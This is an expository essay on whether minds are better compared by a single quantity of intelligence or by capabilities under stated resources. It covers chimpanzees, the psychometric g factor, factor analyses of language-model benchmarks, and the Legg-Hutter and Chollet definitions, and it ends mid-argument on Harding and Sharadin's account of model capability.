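# Capability and intelligence as measures for comparing minds, and whether some tasks stay out of reach at any cost

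## Two questions about comparing minds

Teachers compare pupils, biologists compare crows with monkeys, and computer scientists compare programs with the people whose work the programs might do. There are two broad ways to compare minds. One is to ask how much intelligence each mind has, treating intelligence as a quantity, like weight. The other is to ask what each mind can do. The two methods will often give the same answer for two pupils in the same class, but they may not for very different minds, such as those of a chimpanzee and a human, a common test case.

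Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living species to humans (*A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution*), and the human line split from theirs an estimated 7 million years ago (*The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*). The human brain resembles an enlarged primate brain, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's according to the review *Emerging brain organoids*. Yet humans have mathematics, medicine and spacecraft, while chimpanzees have none of these, rather than a third as much.

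This gap raises two questions. The first is whether to describe it as a difference in the amount of intelligence or in what the two species can do. The second is whether chimpanzees would arrive at algebra given enough time, memory, teaching and company, or whether there are tasks that no chimpanzee could do however much of these they had.

The fact that chimpanzees have no algebra today doesn't show that they never could, because humans had none for most of their history either. A commenter under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* puts the origin of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years ago, farming at about 12,000 and writing at perhaps 5,000. An observer who visited Earth 50,000 years ago would have found no farms or writing in either species, and would have been wrong to conclude that neither would ever have them. No human builds a spacecraft alone, either. Another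 commenter in the same thread remarks that a person raised by chimpanzees would still be human but would have far less influence over the world. Anyone comparing the species has to specify whether "what humans can do" means what one untaught person can do, what one person with schooling can do, or what several billion people with libraries and factories can do.

### Task, capability, intelligence and resources

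Four terms help make such comparisons clear. A *task* consists of a goal, a test of success, and the conditions under which someone must meet the goal. For example, "multiply 347 by 286 without a calculator and get exactly 99,242" is a task, but "be good at arithmetic" is not, because it has no test of success.

A *capability* is what a being can do with a given amount of time, tools and training, and with a given reliability. A shop assistant may be able to do a particular multiplication on paper in two minutes, nine times out of ten, but be unable to do it in his head. Both facts describe his capability, and they don't conflict because the conditions differ.

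*Intelligence as a quantity* is the idea that each mind has some amount of general intelligence, and that this one amount explains its success across tasks. A teacher relies on this idea when she calls one pupil brighter than another and expects the brighter one to do better at geometry, French and chess before either has tried them. In an article that ThePrint carried, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a folk belief that intelligence is a magical substance people are born with in varying quantities. She says this belief is very common among AI researchers but thinks it makes no sense from the standpoint of cognitive science.

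*Resources* are whatever a being has to work with: time, memory, tools, energy, instruction, and copies of itself. For the multiplication, they might be a pencil, a sheet of paper, ten minutes and a lesson in long multiplication. A computer program can have copies running in many places at once, and a shop that puts five equally able assistants on a stocktaking job is using something close to copies.

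### The ladder of minds

The simplest form of the quantity view is a line with minds marked along it. Medieval scholars had a similar idea in the ladder of being, which ran from minerals up through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gave a modern version in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on Read the Sequences. He observes that people deal only with other people in daily life, so their scale of intelligence has the "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. He redraws it with a mouse at the left, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein close together, and the line continues to the right past Einstein. He places the two humans close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and whatever sets Einstein apart is minor compared with the difference between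 either man and a chimpanzee.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that it seemed wrong to him, and that Einstein belonged far to the right. It is hard to say what measurement would have settled their disagreement, because of the assumptions a person makes in drawing the line at all.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the linear model of intelligence, in which any two minds are either level or one is ahead of the other. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and there is no privileged way to sort and weight them. One researcher could build a formula that combines performance on all of them into a single score, but another could build an equally plausible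 formula that gives a very different result. Humans cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and how much that counts against them depends on which abilities the formula includes and how it weights them. A neuroscience review, *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, takes a similar position on animals, that it is not meaningful to call large-brained primates uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals.

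The objection to ranking minds on a single line applies only when each mind does better than the other at some tasks. If one mind did better at every task on every reasonable list, all the formulas would rank the pair the same way, whatever their weights. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how mixed the results are for the minds being compared.

The ladder also needs meaningful distances between its rungs. Yudkowsky claims that the gap between chimpanzee and human is far larger than the gap between one human and another, but a ranking gives only the order. Forecasts of exponential growth in machine intelligence also need amounts, because a rank cannot double. Scott Alexander faced this problem in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He used the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size, as a rough stand-in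 for an animal's intelligence, and gave values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee's score is five times the mouse's and the human's is only three times the chimpanzee's, so the lower gap is larger by ratio. The upper gap is larger by subtraction, at 5 against 2. He did not know which to use. The choice does little harm for weight or length, which have agreed units and a clear zero, but nobody has fixed either for intelligence across species.

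Alexander also uses a made-up "Zoological IQ" to show how much intuitions can shift. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Einstein is then further from the average person (100 points) than the average person is from a mouse (90). The ratios give the opposite ordering, since Einstein scores twice as high as the average person, who scores ten times as high as the mouse. Alexander took a wide human range seriously because Katja Grace, who studies the history of progress in AI, had found that chess programs needed about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If the human range were as narrow as Yudkowsky drew it, one might expect programs to have crossed it quickly. But chess is a single task, and there is no agreed way to convert years of engineering work into differences in intelligence.

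Finally, the line continues past Einstein. Yudkowsky fills that part with planet-sized brains and other minds from science fiction, though he concedes that generalizing from fiction is a fallacy. Some writers doubt that the part of the line above humans resembles the part below. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that human concepts already apply to any possible mind, however able. For instance, such a mind would have finite resources, so a human who knows game theory and evolutionary theory can predict that patterns of information inside it will compete for them. Chimpanzees have no comparable grasp of human politics or science. If Vinding is right, a mind could far exceed humans in many respects, and its relation to humans would still differ from that of humans to chimpanzees. However, the argument concerns what humans can understand in outline, and a person may grasp the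 general principles of something but be unable to work out the details.

Someone who accepts all of this still has to ask how much a mind's place on the line explains. The main post in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises the less discussed case of chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees presumably rank higher, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not reshape their surroundings to suit themselves. The author, who describes the post as underinformed musings, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverer animal controls the local ecosystem. Humans are the only case, and from it the author infers a qualitative difference between humans and all other animals. That inference is reasonable, but a steady increase in an amount can also produce an abrupt change in results, as when water warms gradually and then boils.

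### Amount, kind and time

The two questions are connected by the difference between amount and kind. If chimpanzee and human minds contain the same ingredients in different amounts, it is natural to expect more time to make up the difference, as a small pump can empty the same pond as a large one if it runs longer. But if the human mind has a component that the chimpanzee's lacks, more time may only produce more of what chimpanzees already do.

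The best-known version of this worry comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that surpasses ours in more than speed. To show the difference, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Most readers will feel that it would not. He adds that the answer might change if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, so he takes the obstacle to be the wiring rather than a lack of time. This is thin evidence, because nobody has run the experiment, and the imagined dog spends its thousand years on ordinary dog life, with no teacher and no way to keep notes.

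The same disagreement came up over chimpanzees on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In *why do people think humans are stupid*, DragonGod wrote that humans can solve many problems that chimpanzees will never solve unless they evolve into something cleverer. One commenter replied that a chimpanzee's brain may be a universal learner to much the same extent as a human's. On that view, the only obstacles to teaching a chimpanzee what a Turing machine is (the standard mathematical model of a computer) are its short life, its small working memory, and the limited time and money people will spend on the lessons. DragonGod strongly disagreed and doubted that anyone could teach the typical chimpanzee mathematics. Both described their own opinions as very uninformed, so the exchange is weak evidence about chimpanzees, but it shows that people can agree that chimpanzees do no mathematics and still disagree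 about why.

Knowing that two minds differ only in amount does not tell us whether more time would close the gap. That depends on the task and on which resources are allowed. A high jumper who can clear 1.5 metres differs only in amount from one who can clear 2 metres, but a thousand more jumps will not get her over the higher bar. A weaker worker carrying bricks, however, can make more trips and still get the wall built. Mental tasks come in both sorts. Someone who can hold seven digits in her head will not hold seventy by trying for a year, though she can record them in a minute with pencil and paper.

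The reverse inference also fails. Alexander describes a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks in the game. It performs a couple of operations per second on a machine capable of billions. Its design is about as different from an ordinary calculator's as it could be, but it does the same sums. He suggests that the human brain, which evolved for other work, may play chess in this roundabout way, by laboriously imitating a chess machine. On his account, a mouse would lack the general-purpose machinery for such imitation, so extra time would not help it. A difference in kind can therefore make a task either slow or impossible, and one has to look at the mechanism to learn which.

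It is also hard to tell a difference in amount from a difference in kind before seeing its results. One of DragonGod's critics asked which features of early human language would have shown an observer that it differed in kind from ape communication, before humans had used it to take over the world. People tend to call a difference one of kind on the basis of the achievements that followed, so the label cannot explain those achievements.

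Comparing minds by capability also leaves open whether enough time would bring every task within reach. A careful record of what chimpanzees have done under certain conditions does not show what they would do under untried ones. Even if some task were proven to be forever beyond them, intelligence could still be a single quantity, just as a high jumper's ability is a single quantity although some heights will always be out of reach.

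The phrase "at any cost" also needs care, because some kinds of help amount to handing the task to somebody else. A commenter on DragonGod's post proposed a thought experiment about this. A vastly superior being puts you in a simulated universe with eternal youth, inexhaustible materials and a computer holding everything humans have ever written. You must find a way out, and the being assures you that this is possible and would be easy for a mind like its own. You may summon companions, but none smarter than you, since otherwise you could summon the mathematician John von Neumann and leave the problem to him. Another commenter answered that he could not see a way out but would start a large family, raise a society and let it work on the problem. The rules restrict whom he may summon but leave open whether his descendants may be smarter than he is.

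## Intelligence as a single quantity

Psychologists have found for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which gives some support to the habit of calling one pupil brighter than another. Computer scientists have written definitions of intelligence that would give a score to any agent, including people, animals and programs. Some of these definitions score agents on how much they achieve, and others on how efficiently they learn.

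### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two tests put people in exactly the same relative positions, and a correlation near 0 means that a person's score on one test barely helps predict their score on the other. *Pathfinder*, a paper on a game-like test of general ability, cites an analysis of more than 460 data sets in which the average correlation between diverse tests was about 0.30. Someone with a large vocabulary is therefore likely to be somewhat better than average at mentally rotating shapes, but there are many exceptions.

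Spearman proposed that one underlying variable, *g*, accounts for the pattern. To extract it, a researcher starts with a table of scores that has a row for each person and a column for each test. She rescales the columns so that every test has the same average and spread, and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. She then finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person, called the first principal component. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test. If the sum captures much of the variation in the table, one number per person can summarize much of the information in that person's row.

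Suppose the tests are geometry, French and chess, and each pair correlates at 0.30. The first component gives the three tests equal weight and accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.30) / 3, or 53 percent, of the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ. With ten tests and the same correlations, the share is (1 + 9 × 0.30) / 10, or 37 percent. Even three unrelated tests would give 33 percent, because the first component always accounts for at least one test's share of the variance. The share depends on both the number of tests and how closely they correlate, so 50 percent from three tests is much less impressive than 50 percent from twelve. In the analysis that *Pathfinder* cites, the first component accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in human scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives a typical range of 40 to 60 percent.

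There is good evidence that *g* is more than a by-product of one choice of tests. Krakauer notes in a review that *g* predicts school attainment, job performance and health. Researchers have also extracted *g* from separate sets of tests, assembled by different people to measure different abilities, and the resulting factors correlated at more than 0.95.

The cause of the pattern is less clear. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would produce it. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later writers have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. But correlations can arise without any such capacity. In a theory that goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests correlate because they share some of them. Another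 theory is that abilities help each other grow, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. Intelligence as a single quantity is supposed to explain success across tasks, so it requires psychological *g*, but most of the evidence is for psychometric *g*.

Even if psychological *g* exists, this general factor describes differences between members of a group. If a teacher added 20 points to every pupil's score on every test, the class would look far more able, but the correlations between tests, and therefore the factor, would not change. If all her pupils had identical scores, there would be no factor, however able they were. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* therefore describes *g* as a feature of the sample, not of any individual in it. The paper adds that ability estimates from standard test theory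 are relative to a population, and that researchers cannot properly compare them with estimates from another population even when both took the same tests.

Differences between groups can also have causes that do not explain differences within a group. Pupils at one school may differ in French because some learn faster than others, while the school as a whole does better than its neighbour because the neighbour does not teach French. Similarly, the fact that *g* explains differences among humans does not by itself show that humans differ from chimpanzees by having more of it.

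### Factors within and between animal species

Researchers look for a general factor in another species by giving many individuals the same set of tasks. They have reported one in mice, dogs, some birds and some non-human primates, and it typically accounts for around 40 percent of the variation, according to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. The mouse results are among the most consistent. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that the first factor explained between 38 and 43 percent of the variance in several mouse experiments with five learning tasks. If the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would explain about 20 percent. A share of 40 percent corresponds to an average correlation of 0.25 between tasks, which is not far below the human figure.

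Some animals do not fit a single-factor account. The pigeon paper reports that song sparrows showed two factors and that some tasks did not belong to the first, though it suggests that the birds' scores may have been unreliable from year to year. The chimpanzee results matter more here. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested children and chimpanzees in 15 physical and social domains and looked at how individuals differed. According to *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species, one factor could not account for the chimpanzees' results.

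Noise could produce such a result, since a chimpanzee whose performance varies from day to day will not show consistent strengths across tasks. In *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) repeatedly tested individual gorillas, orangutans, bonobos and chimpanzees on five tasks and found that their cognitive abilities were stable. This makes it less likely that ape scores are mostly noise, although the five tasks were not the ones Herrmann used.

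Two abilities can go together across species without going together within each species. One species may beat another at both memory and tool use, for example, even if the members of each species with the best memories are no better than the rest with tools. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, complained that most comparative work had looked at rodents or at differences between large groups of species. They gave a broad set of tasks to individual cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, and reported evidence of general intelligence in them.

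Differences between closely related primates often depend on the type of task. *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons took the same tests of physical and social understanding, and no general factor could explain how the two species differed. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, found that bonobos did better on tasks about what others think and want, while chimpanzees did better with tools and physical causes. They link this to how the animals live, since chimpanzees rely more on tools to get food and bonobos are more cautious and socially tolerant. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that a larger comparison of apes with young children also led researchers to reject a difference in general intelligence. A single quantity might still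 work reasonably well for comparing species that are much further apart, such as a mouse and a chimpanzee.

Finding a factor in two species does not show that it is the same thing in both. *Intra-individual variation* suggests that animals' scores may depend more on learning by association, while humans are more likely to work out rules. If so, the most able mouse and the most able human would each outperform the rest of their group for different reasons, and there would be no shared quantity that the human had more of. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* notes that researchers still debate the biological meaning of *g* even in humans.

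### Factors in language models

Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. They are convenient for factor analysis because developers publish many of them and test them on standard sets of questions called benchmarks. A researcher can treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

The best-known early study is by Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models on 12 tests in 2024. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.73, far above the 0.30 found in humans, and that the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of adjustable values in a model. This factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The same paper describes an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023), which examined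 29 models and identified three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and the basic modelling of language. But comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.51 and 0.43, so a general factor could still underlie all three.

Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted a single factor and found some leftover patterns that depended on content. For example, models that did well on a test of everyday common sense did somewhat worse than expected on a test of resisting popular falsehoods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75 percent of the total variance. The paper takes this as evidence of a general capability and also as a fault in current testing, since many of the benchmarks seem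 to measure the same thing. Kearns (2026), as summarised in *One Capability or Many?*, found a single factor that explained 72 percent of the variance shared by the tests. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because shared variance is only part of total variance. *One Capability or Many?* also remarks that the number of factors found alongside the general one depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data.

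Krakauer looked at how the factor changes over time, using scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete scores on five of these, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance. Part of this is progress, since later models are better than early ones at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the share fell to 77 percent, which is still high.

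Krakauer then split the models by period and used four benchmarks. The share was 92 percent for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent for the next seven, and 64 percent for four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer. He takes this as a sign that the general factor is splintering, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. When he instead added models one at a time and kept the older ones in, the share stayed above 90 percent.

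He also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. A negative average is expected, because removing the first component from five tests of nearly equal weight forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53), so there do seem to be narrower abilities under the general one.

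The high correlations have several possible causes besides a common capacity. As Krakauer notes, models are not a random sample from a natural population. They learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers know the benchmarks and try to do well on them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the comparison with human test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The language-model studies give the clearest examples of minds that one number can describe fairly well, but that may be because one industry built them in much the same way.

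### A score for any agent

An IQ score would not help much in comparing a person with a machine, because it gives someone's position within a larger group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute score for anything from a fly to a computer program. They surveyed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

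In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number. Rewards stand in for goals because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog, and animal psychologists use food in the same way. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing actions, and μ is one environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short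 program can print it, while a long string of random digits has no description much shorter than itself. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of description halves it.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth.

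The measure puts simple programs in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, also scores low because chess is a complex environment with a tiny weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A basic learner that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best, would beat Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. A longer memory or the ability to plan ahead would raise its score further. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They thought the human brain might be so specialised for its own senses that some learning programs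 would score about as well.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) therefore calls the measure a definition, not a test. The paper describes a trial of a more practical test that is also based on the mathematics of complexity. Humans and simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces, and the humans did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, and noted its simple patterns and narrow range of environments. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it relied on a prior belief that humans are more intelligent than those programs, and a formula was supposed to make such beliefs unnecessary.

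### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others. Agent B earns nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent by this measure.

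However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes some idealised computer, the reference machine, which determines that language. Another machine might have a built-in command for the second environment and need a longer program for the first, making the lengths, say, 3, 1 and 2 bits.

| | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | Weight of environment 3 | Score of A | Score of B |
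|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Second machine | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

B is now six times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed. By a theorem, switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits. In this example the order reversed even though no length changed by more than 2 bits, and so no weight changed by more than a factor of four.

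Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large, and they concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". To give AIXI a low score, they choose a reference machine that gives 99.9 percent of the weight, say, to one environment. In it, AIXI's opening move leads to zero reward forever and any other opening move leads to the full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as one likes.

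Leike and Hutter say that researchers should regard these contrived machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One attempt tried to derive a preferred set from how easily machines can simulate one another, but the process does not settle on one. Another idea is to allow only machines that need just a short program to imitate some standard machine. Someone must still choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes. The same work contrasts this problem with pure prediction, where changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors. A predictor can recover from a bad start, but an agent in Leike and Hutter's environments can lose everything with its first move.

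Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents would act differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking minds therefore can't be answered by pointing to a mind that does better at everything. A clear ranking is possible only over a smaller set of environments, which someone has to choose. That choice matters a great deal when comparing a chess program with a rat.

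### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by what an agent achieves, regardless of how. They would call a machine intelligent if it succeeded everywhere by looking up answers in a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter show that such a table can score well on this measure. A program that stores AIXI's moves for a long enough initial period can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because rewards in the distant future count for very little.

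In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) attributes this kind of success to the built-in knowledge or training data that engineers supply. With unlimited amounts of either, they can give a system any level of skill at a task, and its performance is then little evidence of how it would handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account the range of tasks, how far they go beyond what the system has already met, the knowledge it started with, and its experience.

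Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 200 games and the other after 5,000. They have the same skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first learned more efficiently. If she had played similar board games for years, some of her advantage came from what she already knew. If programmers write good chess strategy into a program, it might beat both players without having learned anything.

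This is why Chollet thinks people drew the wrong conclusion about machines from chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn, and we can reasonably expect them to be able to learn other things. We can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in another way, because the intelligence in a chess program may be that of the people who wrote it.

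Psychologists similarly distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up through learning, as *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)*, a paper on a test for children, explains. The general factor in language models may be closer to the crystallised kind. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe their results as achievement and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, though they studied models from 2024 and earlier.

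Learning efficiency also affects whether time can make up for ability. Legg and Hutter observe that someone who tries a vast number of possible solutions may eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence. On Chollet's definition, too, an inefficient learner may reach the same skill as an efficient one after more experience, or it may stop improving at a lower level. How quickly it learned at first would not be enough to tell which will happen.

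The definition is hard to apply to very different minds because it requires an estimate of what each of them started out knowing. Chollet proposed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to compare people with AI systems. He designed the puzzles to depend on knowledge as close as possible to what humans have from birth. This suits his aim of measuring human-like intelligence, but an animal with different innate knowledge would start at a disadvantage. A researcher also has to choose which tasks to include, so the weighting problem remains.

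### Generality in place of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that people who test language models measure generality instead of intelligence. They argue that researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is and that tests of it do not predict what users need. They compared models' scores on two versions of ARC with their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not always rank higher. The evidence is limited because votes depend on style and tone as well as ability.

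Dhar and her co-authors separate three assumptions that people often make together. Generality is the assumption that a system should do well over a broad range of tasks. Stability is the assumption that some fixed list of tasks is enough to test for this. Realism is the assumption that a real inner quantity, intelligence, produces the success. They keep only generality, which they define as a model's average performance over tasks, where a probability distribution *Q* gives how often each task comes up.

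A thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo is meant to show that generality does not need the other assumptions. The first engineer aims for the best average over all three games and gets a flexible robot. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a quantity of "athletic intelligence" that would serve for every game, but none exists because the games make conflicting demands. These outcomes are invented, so they are not evidence that real systems lack a common quantity. For language models, one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance over ten benchmarks, which suggests that a single number can summarize much of their performance. The thought experiment does make it plausible that an engineer can pursue broad ability without believing in such a quantity.

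Average performance over *Q* is a weighted sum, like Legg and Hutter's score, so agents A and B would change places under a different *Q* just as they did under a different reference machine. A company choosing a program for its staff can base *Q* on the work its staff do, but there is no comparable basis for choosing *Q* when comparing a human with a chimpanzee.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average is not enough, because a system that fails only at the easiest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only at the hardest. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, plot how often the system succeeds at each level, and calculate the spread *S* of its successes along the difficulty scale. They define generality as 1/*S*, so a system scores well if its successes lie close together. A system that passes every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond gets about 3.46, while one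 that passes every task up to difficulty 4 gets only 0.43, even though it can do everything the first can and much more. Generality in this sense measures how tightly a system's successes cluster, and it must be paired with a separate measure of how difficult a task the system can manage.

### Measuring a chimpanzee

A researcher can use factor analysis on chimpanzees' test scores to see whether those with better memories also tend to be better with tools. Herrmann's results suggest that one factor is not enough to describe how chimpanzees differ. Even a single factor would only have placed each animal relative to other chimpanzees, without showing how it compares with a human. Pooling the scores of both species would not solve this. If humans did better on every test, the tests would correlate in the pooled data even if they were unrelated within each species, and the resulting factor would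 mostly reflect the gap between the species.

Legg and Hutter's definition gives every chimpanzee a score in principle, on the same scale as every human. Nobody can calculate that score, and which of two animals scores higher could depend on the choice of reference machine. Even an approximate test would have practical problems, since a chimpanzee that fails may have misunderstood the apparatus. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, and that when researchers guide an animal with rewards, it is hard to separate the animal's ability to solve the task from its ability to work out what the task is. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose keeping the task the same and designing a suitable interface for each species, which must not give away part of the solution or hide information that the others receive.

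Chollet's definition is useful in a different way because it draws attention to schooling. An adult who can do algebra has had years of lessons, so comparing them with an untaught chimpanzee shows very little about how efficiently either learns. A fairer experiment would give both the same lessons and record their progress, with some allowance for what each species knows from birth. It might show that the chimpanzee needs fifty times as many lessons as the human to learn the meaning of a symbol. The researchers would still not know whether another thousand lessons would be enough for it to learn algebra.

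## Capability as what a being can do under stated conditions

Comparing minds by capability means asking which tasks each of them can do, but the word "can" has more than one meaning. A surgeon on a train with no instruments can remove an appendix in the sense that she knows how, but not in the sense that she could do it there. Stating the resources and the required reliability avoids this confusion. A being is capable of a task, with given resources and at a reliability of 90 percent, if it would succeed in at least nine out of ten attempts with those resources. This definition concerns what would happen, so a being can meet it without ever having been tested.

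### Ability, opportunity and performance

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) borrow philosophy's distinction between generic and specific abilities. A baseball player may be able to hit home runs without being able to hit one on the next pitch. A surgeon on a train has the generic ability to remove an appendix but lacks the specific one. People who ask what chimpanzees can do usually mean generic ability. A chimpanzee in a bare cage can't crack a nut with a stone because it has no stone, which doesn't show that it lacks the generic ability.

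A being with both the ability and the opportunity will still fail sometimes. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes when he is distracted or the light is poor. These mistakes don't change his competence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly points out that a language model may fail a question because the wording is ambiguous or the marking software misreads the answer. The paper defines capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of questions with similar conditions, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

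Kevin might also pass a test without being able to spot forgeries, because he has seen those vases before and memorised their labels, or because the forgeries happen to be the most worn and he is sorting by wear. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case, the language model BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

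### What a model would do if it tried

According to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers count a model as able to do something if there are some conditions under which it reliably does it. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer every time without doing any addition, so this definition is too broad. Harding and Sharadin instead define a model as capable of a task if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries.

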